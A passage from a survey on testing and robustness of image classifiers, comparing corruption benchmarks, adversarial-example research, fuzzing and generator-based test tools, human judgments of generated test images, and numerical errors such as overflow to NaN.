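| Contrast | 85.3% | 61% | 71% | 89% |
| Snow | 86.7% | 68% | 78% | 101% |
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 71% | 80% | 104% |
| Frosted glass | 82.6% | 74% | 89% | 126% |

Over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50's relative score was 105%, meaning it lost slightly more accuracy to corruptions than AlexNet had. Years of progress on clean pictures had brought almost no progress on this measure. Larger networks did better, with ResNeXt-101 reaching an mCE of 62.2% and a relative score of 80.1%. These figures describe networks designed between 2012 and 2017 and are weak evidence of how today's leading models would do.

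A program that removed noise from the photographs made ResNet-50 less robust, raising its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 82.1%, probably because it also removed fine detail from pictures that had no noise. Geirhos and colleagues reported in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) that networks trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion but did extremely badly on others.

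Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, a collection of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. They counted how often a network's prediction changed between neighbouring frames. ResNet-18's prediction changed 15.6% of the time when the picture's scale changed by one small step. This check needs no labels, and software engineers would call it metamorphic testing.

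### What a benchmark measures and what a search finds

ImageNet-C measures an average, while a failure search looks for the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich write the two quantities as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}P(f(x+\delta)=y).$$

The left expression is the network's average accuracy over a set of corruptions C. The right expression is its accuracy under the most damaging small change δ, where b limits the size of δ.

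DeepXplore made ResNet-50 disagree with two other networks on 1,996 of 2,000 photographs by changing the brightness. On ImageNet-C, brightness changes raised ResNet-50's error rate from 24% to about 32%. The brightness ranges may have differed, but both results can be true of the same network. Nearly every photograph has some brightness level that causes a failure, even though a typical level usually doesn't. A carmaker that wants to compare two networks, or to estimate how often one will fail, needs a figure like ImageNet-C's rather than the tools' failure counts.

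Average accuracy can also hide serious weaknesses. Engstrom and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 60.9% accurate when each picture was rotated and shifted once at random, but for nearly every picture, some combination of rotation and shift on the grid produced a wrong answer. A car that records thousands of slightly different views of the same sign may eventually record one that its network misclassifies.

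Another gap in ImageNet-C is that it is meant to apply only one corruption at a time. It combined corruptions by accident, because Hendrycks and Dietterich released the corrupted pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested a network that they had trained on noisy photographs. It classified 57% of the photographs with the strongest Gaussian noise correctly before compression and 10% after it, although people can hardly see the difference. Nobody had searched for this failure. A tool that combines several changes, as DeepTest does, is better suited to finding such interactions than a benchmark of single corruptions.

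How well benchmark rates reflect robustness also depends on how a system will be used. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, quotes the objection that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes that the model has no information about the corruption, even after encountering it many times. A car driving in fog, for example, records thousands of foggy frames in a row, and its model could adapt to them.

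### Who came first

The table gives the earliest study of each kind of change among those discussed here. Earlier ones may exist.

| Change | Robustness researchers | Testing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, shift, scaling | Fawzi and Frossard, 2015 | DeepTest, 2017 |
| Blur and contrast | Dodge and Karam, 2016 | DeepTest, 2017 |
| Uniform brightness | Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018 | DeepXplore, 2017 |
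| Fog | Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018 | DeepTest, 2017 |
| Snow | Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018 | DeepRoad, 2018 |

The testers were not the first to find that geometric changes, blur or contrast cause errors, though they did measure the effect on steering. They have a stronger claim to being first on brightness and weather, because DeepXplore and DeepTest preceded ImageNet-C by about a year. But others were also studying degraded images at the time. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention a 2017 dataset of degraded traffic signs and a 2017 study that used impulse noise to mislead Google's image service. VeriVis later misled the same service by changing brightness.

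The robustness researchers seem to have reached their results independently of the testing tools. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), Engstrom et al. and Ford et al. cite none of the tools.

### How adversarial examples are linked to random noise

Ford and colleagues argued that adversarial examples have the same cause as the errors models make on inputs with random noise, a type of corruption.

The toy cat classifier from the first part, with its 1,000 pixels and weights of ±0.1, shows why. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel typically moves the photograph's score of 0.5 by 0.32, so about 6% of the noisy copies fall below zero and are misclassified. A typical noisy copy lies at a Euclidean distance of 3.2 from the original. But the nearest misclassified image is only 0.16 away, because an attacker can choose the sign of every change. A 6% error rate in noise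 therefore implies an adversarial example 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy.

For any classifier of this linear kind, the distance from a picture x₀ to the nearest error is

$$d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

E is the set of pictures that the classifier gets wrong, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and μ is the error rate in that noise. Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the values below it. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away from the original.

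Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several of them. They used PGD to estimate the distance to the nearest error, and for most pictures it was close to the predicted value. They also used a theorem that holds for every classifier. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is under half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. On this view, small adversarial perturbations need no special explanation, because we should expect errors nearby given how often networks fail in noise.

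The theorem concerns Gaussian noise and says nothing about fog or rain. Ford and colleagues therefore tested networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions of the same kind as ImageNet-C to small photographs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained against PGD and one trained on noisy pictures (σ = 0.1). These are average accuracies over the five severities:

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise |
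|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Frosted glass | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and most kinds of blur but greatly reduced it in fog and at low contrast. This is partly because adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. At the mildest contrast change, the ordinary network got 94.7% right and the adversarially trained one 86.7%. Between the mildest and strongest changes, the ordinary network lost 9 percentage points and the adversarially trained one lost 31.

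Ford and colleagues did not explain the harm. It may occur because a network trained to ignore small differences between pixels also ignores the faint outlines that remain in fog.

Other evidence on the link between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruptions is mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that an adversarial defence that attackers had already defeated still made a network's answers about 40% less likely to change between frames on a version of ImageNet-P with smaller pictures. But on MNIST, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary one. Much of the early work on coverage used MNIST, so its results may not carry over to photographs. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) objects that an earlier argument for treating the two as separate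 rested on only a few kinds of change.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found that adversarial errors differ in kind from ordinary test errors. In an artificial task with a known class boundary, ordinary errors lay mostly near the boundary, on pictures people would also find difficult, whereas adversarial errors were almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. Training with Gaussian noise removed about 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest resembled ordinary errors on hard pictures. This benefit of noise training fits Ford and colleagues' account.

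### What it means to go beyond adversarial examples

If failures on noisy images and adversarial examples share a cause, a tool that adds noise to an image may change it by more than a small perturbation and still not find a separate defect. Distance from the seed image is therefore a poor test of whether a failure is of a new kind. It is more useful to check whether making the network resistant to adversarial examples also removes the failure.

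By that standard, failures from noise are largely the same problem as adversarial examples, and so are many failures from blur. Failures from rotation are separate, because adversarial training gives little protection against them. Failures from fog and low contrast are also separate, and a developer who tested only against PGD could make them worse without noticing. This strengthens the case for DeepTest, because work on adversarial examples probably would not have fixed its fog errors, although the networks in Ford and colleagues' experiment classified small photographs rather than steering cars. DeepXplore's brightness failures are harder to classify, because changes in brightness had little effect on any of the three networks in that experiment.

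### Sensei and other meetings of the two fields

The most direct comparison between the two fields' methods came from software engineers. Gao, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, presented Sensei, a tool that searches for difficult versions of each training picture while the network is still learning. It works as follows:

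1. For each picture, Sensei keeps a small set of recipes, such as "rotate by 1°, shift by 2 pixels, shear by −0.15".
2. Before each pass through the training data, it makes new recipes by altering one step at random or by joining parts of two existing recipes.
3. It applies every new recipe to the original picture and measures the network's error on the result.
4. The network trains on the version with the highest error, and the best recipes go on to the next pass.

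Engstrom and colleagues had proposed a simpler method, which draws ten random versions of each picture at every pass and trains on the one the network handles worst. Gao and colleagues also gave Sensei ten versions per pass, so the main difference was that Sensei's search used results from earlier passes. Gao and colleagues adopted the same limits on rotation and shift as Engstrom and colleagues, and counted a test picture as correct only if the network labelled all its altered versions correctly.

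| Training method | Three kinds of change | Six kinds of change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| One random version per pass | 65.8% | 43.8% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 75.3% | 59.4% |
| Sensei | 79.9% | 66.0% |

These are averages over 15 networks for three kinds of change and 13 for six. Sensei's guided search beat the worst-of-ten method on every network. Its lead grew from 4.6 points with three kinds of change to 6.6 with six, probably because ten random draws cover less of a larger space. DeepXplore and DeepTest lacked this comparison with random search.

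However, Sensei was guided by the network's error, which gradient attacks also try to raise. Gao and colleagues mention neuron coverage as a possible alternative but did not use it for these results. They also compared Sensei with the older method of finding failures in a finished network and then retraining it for five passes, as in DeepXplore. On CIFAR-10, retraining reached 43.7% and Sensei 70.7%. Sensei thus improved training against rotations, shifts and similar changes that robustness researchers already knew were harmful. The tests used the same kinds of change as the training, so they don't show whether the benefit extends to fog or blur.

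Other testers moved towards robustness research at about the same time. In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (2020), Zhong, Tian and Ray observed that earlier work had mostly focused on small perturbations, and studied natural changes instead. Tian and Ray had helped to build DeepTest. *DeepRepair* (2020) repairs networks by learning the visual style of the pictures they fail on and adding that style to the training data. Its developers tested it on 15 kinds of degradation and compared it with four existing ways of enlarging the training data.

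*FuzzInsight* (2026), a study of coverage-guided testing, still borrows input changes that are common in robustness evaluation, because they are closer to real operating conditions than adversarial changes to single pixels.

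## Generated images and whether people agree that the network is wrong

A tool can test changes such as fog, rotation or brightness only after a programmer has thought of each one and coded it. In 2021 Dunn and colleagues tried to remove that limit by searching for failures among images generated by a neural network, which can vary the setting, shape or colour of things without anybody naming those features first. They claimed to find faults that existing methods could not detect. But changes this large may also change an image's correct label, so most of the useful evidence about these tools comes from people who looked at the images.

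### Shifting activations inside a generator

The tool uses BigGAN, an image generator that learned from ImageNet's photographs. It takes a label, such as "palace", and a list of random numbers, and turns them into a picture layer by layer. The early layers mostly determine coarse features such as the shapes and positions of objects, and the late layers determine textures and edges. Dunn and colleagues add a change to what the layers pass on:

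$$o_i = g_i(o_{i-1}) + p_i .$$

Here g_i is the generator's i-th layer, o_i is its changed output, and p_i is a list of changes, one for each neuron. If every p_i is zero, the generator draws its original picture. The team changed only the first six of 18 layers. The search works as follows:

1. BigGAN draws a seed, for example a palace. The tool assumes that the label it asked for is correct and keeps the seed if the tested network agrees.
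2. The tool picks a wrong label, such as "castle", and computes how a change to each generator neuron would affect the tested network's confidences.
3. It adjusts the neurons in the direction that favours "castle", and repeats this until "castle" leads every other label by a set margin.

The method is a gradient attack that works on the generator's neurons instead of on pixels, and it doesn't use neuron coverage. A test took 0.8 minutes on average.

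The tool relies on the same assumption as a pixel attack, that a small enough change keeps the label. But a small change in an early layer can move a dog across a lawn, which alters every pixel the dog leaves or enters. In a sample of 1,000 seeds, every finished test was farther from its seed than the usual limits for pixel attacks allow, so these failures are clearly outside the small-perturbation set.

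### Eight planted faults

Dunn and colleagues planted eight known faults to check whether the tool could reveal them. For one, they retrained a classifier on images of castles and palaces, labelling each image "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy. They generated 200 tests for each faulty network, half in each direction, and counted how often the picture changed as expected from the fault. For example, a palace that gained clouds before the network called it a castle would count.

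| First label and its false cue | Second label and its false cue | Tests revealing the fault, first to second | Second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp, strong colours | Volcano, weak colours | 94% | 88% |
| Palace, clear sky | Castle, cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf, snow | Husky, grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange, with leaves | Lemon, without leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screen, switched on | Monitor, switched off | 48% | 32% |
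| German shepherd, tongue in | Golden retriever, tongue out | 25% | 34% |
| Screwdriver, sloping down | Ballpoint pen, sloping up | 21% | 9% |
| Coffee mug, handle on right | Cup, handle on left | 15% | 16% |

The high figures are convincing, because a tester will probably notice if clouds appear in two-thirds of the palace images before the network changes its answer. The low figures are harder to interpret, because the researchers judged the images themselves, knew what to look for, and did not count how often handles or slopes change when a network has no planted fault.

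Dunn and colleagues argued, without measuring it, that the corresponding figure for existing methods is 0%. That is right for tiny pixel changes, which can't add a cloud. But a simple program can change colour saturation, so the figure is less convincing for the alps and volcanoes, where the tool did best. Hosseini and Poovendran had already misled classifiers in 2018 by shifting hue and saturation.

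Ordinary photographs can reveal the planted faults too. The team confirmed that each fault was present by testing the network on a small set of photographs with the opposite bias, such as castles under a clear sky. But a tester has to suspect that the sky matters before collecting such a set. The generator's main advantage is that its images can draw attention to the sky when the tester hasn't thought of it.

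That advantage mostly disappeared on a network without planted faults. For EfficientNet-B4, one of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers at the time, the tool produced at least 200 failures for every pair of labels, but none of them pointed to a simple rule such as "cloudy means castle". Dunn and colleagues suggest that the network relies on features that people have no concepts for. They may be right, but a developer still could not tell from these failures what to fix.

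### Whether adversarial training removes the failures

Dunn and colleagues then asked whether the EfficientNet failures had the same cause as ordinary adversarial examples. They took tests made for EfficientNet and for an ordinary ResNet50 and ran them on two other ResNet50 networks trained to resist small pixel changes. They reasoned that if the causes were the same, these two networks should do about equally well on both sets of tests.

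| Tests made for | Adversarially trained network | Correct on pixel-change tests | Correct on generator tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | Network 1 | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet | Network 2 | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet50 | Network 1 | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet50 | Network 2 | 32% | 22% |

The gap is 29 points for the EfficientNet tests but only 10 or 11 for the ResNet50 tests. Some of the gap may be unrelated to a new kind of fault.

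One reason is that some pictures no longer matched the label of their seed. The team estimated from earlier experiments with people that about 80% of the pictures kept their seed's label. If so, accuracy on those pictures was at most 27%/0.8, or about 34%, still far below 56%.

A bigger problem is that some seeds may not have shown what their labels said. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) had five judges vote on BigGAN's pictures before any change. The tested classifier had accepted all of these pictures, but the majority of judges rejected about 53 of every 192, or 28%, because they did not match their labels. If the seeds in 2021 were similar, only about 0.72 × 0.8 = 58% of the tests showed the right thing, and accuracy on those could have been as high as 47%. If the pixel tests started from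 real photographs, that would leave a gap of only nine points. If they also started from generated pictures, the correction for bad seeds would apply to both columns and the gap would stay wide.

Even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two adversarially trained networks are only 57.9% and 55.5% accurate, so their scores of 56% and 53% suggest that pixel changes made for EfficientNet hardly affected them. A similar comparison for the generator tests would require their accuracy on the same generated pictures before the change, which the 2021 paper does not give. If that accuracy was 55%, the changes eliminated about half of the correct answers, but if it was 35%, most of the errors were there from the start.

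The 2020 study avoids both problems. It used only seeds that the tested network labelled correctly and that most judges accepted, and it attacked each network separately. The researchers measured how much they had to change the generator's neurons before the network gave a wrong label chosen in advance. A larger number means a more robust network, but numbers can only be compared within the same column.

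| Network | First six layers (coarse changes) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| ResNet50, trained against PGD | 33 | 21 | 141 |
| ResNet50, trained against a one-step attack | 29 | 22 | 102 |

The adversarially trained networks withstood much larger fine changes than the ordinary ones, but were misled by coarse changes only about a third as large as those needed to mislead the ordinary ones. Their lower accuracy may contribute to the weakness against coarse changes, but it can't explain their resistance to fine ones. This is good evidence that coarse changes to shape and setting exploit a separate weakness, and that adversarial training can make it worse. Ford and colleagues had found the same for fog and low contrast. On MNIST digits, adversarial training made no difference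 against coarse changes.

### Machine-learning researchers had searched generators in 2018

Machine-learning researchers had been searching image generators for failures for several years by then. Zhao, Dua and Singh, in work published in 2018, found the generator input that corresponds to a given picture and searched nearby for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, did without the given picture. They searched for a generator input z that minimises

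$$-\log f\big(y_t \mid g(z,y_s)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1 D(z,z_0)\;-\;\lambda_2 \log c\big(y_s \mid g(z,y_s)\big),$$

where g(z, y_s) is the generated picture, y_s its intended label and y_t the wrong label that the search is aiming for. The first term falls as the tested network f becomes more confident in the wrong label. The second penalises z for straying too far from a random starting point z₀, so that the search doesn't keep ending at the same picture. In the third, a separate classifier c has to keep recognising the intended label, as the other networks do in DeepXplore.

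Song and colleagues showed each result to five people and counted a success only if most of them saw the intended label.

| Adversarially trained network for | Success of small-change attacks | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Faces, labelled male or female | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the generated pictures had to produce a particular wrong label, while the older attacks could produce any wrong label, which is easier. The team also attacked a digit network that was mathematically guaranteed to get at most 5.8% of digits wrong when each pixel changed by no more than 0.1. People accepted 88.8% of the generated failures for this network. These failures did not violate the guarantee, which covered only small changes.

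Other classifiers correctly labelled between 77% and 95% of the valid digits generated for one network, so comparing the networks' labels would also have exposed most of these errors.

These results show that failures outside the reach of pixel attacks, on networks trained to resist such attacks, were known three years before the 2021 tool. Dunn and colleagues added changes to the generator's inner layers, which give the search more kinds of change to choose from. But in their 2020 paper they described the generator's input as carrying the coarsest features, and snow, clouds and grass are coarse, so the older search might have revealed several of the planted faults. Nobody tried it. Their experiments therefore support the phrase "previously undetectable" only in comparison with pixel attacks.

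Song and colleagues called their generated images "unrestricted adversarial examples", which they defined as any images that people can label but the classifier labels differently. Under this definition every mistake is an adversarial example, including a misread digit in the ordinary test set, so no testing tool could find anything else. The dispute about testing tools is only worth having under the narrower definition, which limits the size of the change to an image.

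### What 220 people saw

A similar check of the software engineers' own tools came from Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*. They compared five tools:

- DeepXplore, which they altered to look for errors in one network instead of disagreements between several.
- DLFuzz, a 2018 tool that adds noise to a seed's pixels to make a wrong answer likelier and to raise neuron coverage.
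- Sinvad, a 2020 tool that adds a random number to one entry of a generator's input at a time. It looks for likely errors or for unusual neuron activity.
- The tool by Dunn and colleagues.
- DeepJanus, which redraws digits as adjustable curves.

Each tool produced 100 failures on MNIST digits and 100 on photographs of house numbers. Every tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 on ImageNet. All the seed images were fives or pizzas. Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 people online and had two of them look at each picture. Each person either chose a label or answered that the picture did not belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded a picture if the two people disagreed about whether it belonged to the task.

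In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of pictures that people considered valid. The second is the share of the valid pictures that still had the seed's label.

| Tool | Digits | House numbers | ImageNet (pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Dunn and colleagues | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
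| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

A reported failure is a real error only if it passes both checks. Multiplying the two shares for house numbers gives about 61% for DeepXplore, 48% for DLFuzz, 37% for Dunn and colleagues' tool, 8% for Sinvad and 5% for DeepJanus. So more than nine in ten of Sinvad's reported failures on house numbers were not errors a developer should fix. Its pictures mostly looked like real house numbers, but people no longer read them as fives, and the network may well have been right.

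The percentages in the ImageNet column are based on very few pictures. People agreed on only ten of Sinvad's 20 pictures and rejected four of those, so its 83% is five of the remaining six. All 20 pizza pictures from Dunn and colleagues' tool were still pizzas, but a tool that kept the label only 86% of the time would still get a perfect score on 20 pictures about once in 20 tries.

Some of DeepXplore's lighting changes left pictures almost completely white or black. The original tool might do somewhat better, since it also requires other networks to keep recognising the picture. Even so, most of the failures DeepXplore found in the study passed both checks on all three datasets, which was true of no other tool.

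The DLFuzz result on house numbers is puzzling, because noise that leaves 99% of handwritten fives readable should not turn half of the house-number fives into other digits. The house-number photographs are small and blurred, and sometimes show part of the neighbouring digit. Assessors agreed on whether a picture was valid only about three times in four. Riccio and Tonella give no figure for unchanged house numbers, so people might have misread many of those too. Another possible reason is that DLFuzz's small changes can add up over many steps.

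### Why a search for failures tends to change the label

Small changes to an image usually preserve its label, as DLFuzz's did on digits and pizzas, but they make a testing tool hard to distinguish from an attack. Riccio and Tonella write that tools that alter pixels mainly produce adversarial inputs, which they consider more relevant to security than to ordinary testing. Generator tools can produce images that no pixel attack would, but people gave a different label to roughly half or more of the tools' valid images of digits and house numbers.

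People may disagree that the network is wrong partly because the search can change the digit itself. If a tool can redraw a five without limits and searches for images that the network confidently reads as "3", it will often produce a three. False alarms make up a larger share of the reports as the network improves. Suppose a tool redraws 1,000 fives at random and 100 of them become other digits. A network with a 10% error rate misreads 90 of the remaining 900 fives, which are real errors. It also correctly reads 90 of the 100 changed digits, but the tool reports these as failures because the answer is no longer "5". Half of the reports are then real errors. With a 1% error rate, there are nine real errors and 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of the reports are real errors.

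Consistent with this account, an earlier study by Riccio and Tonella found that failures generated for a good network were more likely to be invalid than those for a poor one.

There are exceptions in both directions. DeepXplore makes large changes to lighting, yet 79% to 94% of its valid pictures kept their labels, because brightness has little to do with what a recognisable picture shows. With DeepJanus, 93% of handwritten digits kept their labels, but only 9% of house numbers did, because its curves describe handwritten digits well and house numbers poorly. People accepted 86% and 90% of the fives that Song and colleagues made to mislead two networks with guarantees, compared with 54% and 58% for the later generator tools in Riccio and Tonella's study. The networks and generators differed, but Song and colleagues also required an extra classifier to keep labelling each picture a five,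 which may have helped.

The size of a change is therefore only a rough guide to whether the original label still applies. It also matters whether the tool can change the features that people use to choose the label.

### The effect of the generator and of the subject

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested how much depends on the generator by using the same search with three types. Two of them were GANs, the family that includes BigGAN, and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. The third was an older type, the variational autoencoder, which gave few usable seeds for ImageNet. The search keeps 25 variants of a generator input, combines and mutates the best ones, and tries to lower the score

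$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_y(x)-\max_{i\neq y}\sigma_i(x),$$

where σ_y is the tested network's confidence in the seed's label and σ_i its confidence in another label i. A score below zero means that the network has changed its answer. This search needs no derivatives.

The team started from 100 seeds per generator and had 364 people judge the failures, two for each picture. These are the counts for the larger of two starting step sizes:

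| Subject | Generator | Apparent failures | Both people found it valid | Valid and label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| Handwritten digits | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small colour photographs | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| Small colour photographs | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
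| Teddy bear (ImageNet) | BigGAN | 85 | 71 | 23 |
| Teddy bear (ImageNet) | Diffusion | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | BigGAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| Pizza (ImageNet) | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The diffusion model did much better than the GANs on colour photographs of objects and worse on digits. It was first trained on colour pictures and adapted poorly to grey ones. On house numbers, people judged only four of its 95 apparent failures to be real errors.

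The ImageNet results also show that judging a tool by pizzas alone is risky. With the diffusion model, 86% of the valid pizzas kept their label, but only 56% of the teddy bears did. With BigGAN, about half of the valid pizzas kept their label, whereas all 20 did when Riccio and Tonella tested Dunn and colleagues' tool, which also uses BigGAN. Both studies tested versions of the VGG network, though not the same one, so much of the difference probably comes from the search. Dunn and colleagues' tool changes inner layers in small steps along the derivative, while the search by Maryam and colleagues mixes halves of different generator inputs.

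Making the search's first step ten times smaller did not reliably keep the labels correct. With the diffusion model, the share of valid pictures that had the right label rose from 18% to 58% on house numbers, but fell from 69% to 62% on small photographs and from 56% to 49% on teddy bears. The search doubles its step whenever it gets stuck, so a small first step can still lead to a large change.

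### Automatic substitutes for human judges

Having people judge generated images is slow and expensive, and researchers often skip it. According to *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the most common way to evaluate a generator of test inputs is still to count the error-revealing inputs it produces with a given amount of resources. A tool can score well on this measure by producing meaningless inputs.

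*Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared four tools, including AdvGAN, which makes small adversarial changes, and DeepFault, which changes a picture to activate neurons that it associates with errors. The paper measured how often the generated pictures misled the network and how far each picture was from its seed. It measured that distance with LPIPS, a score that compares the features another network detects in the two pictures. A low score means that they look alike.

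| Tool | Digits: success, distance | Small photographs: success, distance | ImageNet: success, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 99.1%, 0.12 | 83.8%, 0.29 | 32.0%, 0.30 |
| Sinvad | 89.0%, 0.29 | 80.2%, 0.56 | 100%, 0.94 |
| DeepFault | 1.0%, 0.17 | 90.0%, 0.61 | 42.6%, 0.44 |
| DeepHunter | 38.2%, 0.45 | 6.0%, 0.23 | 2.3%, 0.22 |

Sinvad's perfect score on ImageNet came from invalid images, some of them completely black. The variational autoencoder it used to generate images in this study could not handle large photographs.

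Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools which cause more errors tend to produce less natural pictures. Their ImageNet figures mostly fit this, but on digits AdvGAN caused the most errors and also stayed closest to the seed images. LPIPS is also a poor measure of naturalness for generated pictures because it measures distance from the seed, and a realistic photograph of the same dog in another pose would be far from its seed. It therefore gives better scores to tools that make small changes, which are the tools most like adversarial attacks.

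Other programs try to assess validity directly. Riccio and Tonella tested two that use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on the classifier's training data, so it should reconstruct unfamiliar pictures badly, and the program rejects any picture whose reconstruction is poor enough. The two programs' results agreed with people's judgments 78% of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people considered most of the pictures valid, so a program that accepted every picture would have agreed with them 88% of the time, averaged the same way.

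Both programs rejected most of DeepXplore's digits, which people could read but which usually had a slightly grey background instead of a black one. On ImageNet, they accepted every picture, including Sinvad's incoherent patches. They also don't check the label, so they accept a five that has been changed into a perfect three.

An object detector can check whether a generated picture shows the object its label names. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) asked seven people what they saw in 699 generated pictures and compared their answers with a detector's. The two agreed on 521 pictures, or 75%. The detector rejected 99 that did contain the right object and passed 79 that didn't. It passed at most 600 pictures (521 + 79), so at least 13% of those it passed did not show what their label said. A classifier's accuracy on such a test set will look worse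 than it is.

### Keeping the pictures recognisable

Some recent work tries to keep the search within recognisable pictures. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) uses a setting that holds the generator closer to typical pictures. Without this restriction, people accepted 11 of 25 generated digits (44%), and each accepted case took 42 seeds. With a moderate restriction, they accepted 80%. A version that adjusts the setting for each seed found 15 accepted cases from 161 seeds, or about 11 seeds each. Only two people judged the pictures, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the reduction in seeds is large. The restriction also stops the search from reaching unusual pictures. These figures do not measure that drawback, which matters because the first testing tools were built to find unusual situations.

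HyNeA, a tool by Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026), in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, takes another approach. It leaves a diffusion model unchanged and attaches a trainable copy of some of its parts, whose influence starts at zero. For each test, the tool first has the diffusion model draw a picture and then adjusts the copy over 2,500 steps to minimise

$$\|x'-x\| \;+\; \omega_{CE}\big(f(x'),\,t\big),$$

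where x is the first picture, x′ the changed one, and t the wrong answer that the search is aiming for. The term ω_CE falls as the tested network f becomes more confident in t. Szegedy and colleagues had also looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. The difference is that HyNeA can make only changes that the diffusion model is able to draw, which should rule out most meaningless patterns of pixels.

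Weissl and colleagues tested HyNeA on ImageNet classifiers, a network that recognises features of faces, and an object detector for street scenes. They report that it found 20% to 100% more relevant failures than two other generator tools in about the same running time, and that people rated its pictures up to 90% more realistic. They asked participants about realism and label preservation separately, which matters because a very realistic picture of a hen is still a false alarm if the seed image showed a cock.

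The team uses the tested network to confirm that each ImageNet seed shows the intended class. In 2020, human judges rejected more than a quarter of BigGAN's seeds, even though those seeds had passed the same check. Diffusion models produce better images than BigGAN, so people would probably reject a smaller share now, but a tester who wants to count real errors still needs people to check both the seeds and the results.

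## Numerical errors, compressed models and library bugs

With generated images, testers often could not tell whether the network or the picture was at fault. But something is wrong, whatever the picture shows, if a network's program returns an invalid number or if two programs that should run the same network give clearly different answers.

### How a rare input produces an invalid number

Computers usually store a network's numbers in a format with a largest possible value, about 3.4 × 10³⁸ in the common 32-bit format. Anything larger becomes "infinity". Infinity divided by infinity has no defined value, so the computer returns NaN ("not a number").

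A classifier turns its raw scores z into confidences with the formula

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

If two labels score 20 and 5, the first gets a confidence of 0.9999997. If a rare input gives scores of 90 and 5, e⁹⁰ is about 1.2 × 10³⁹, which is too large to store. The first confidence then becomes infinity divided by infinity, which gives NaN. A careful programmer prevents this by first subtracting the largest score from both. The true result stays the same, but the computer now works with e⁰ and e⁻⁸⁵ and returns a confidence of 1.

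Logarithms fail when their input is rounded to zero. The usual training error is −Σ yᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the network's confidence in label i, and yᵢ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. If the confidence in a wrong label is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its logarithm is minus infinity. Multiplying that by yᵢ = 0 gives NaN, even when the network's answer is right.

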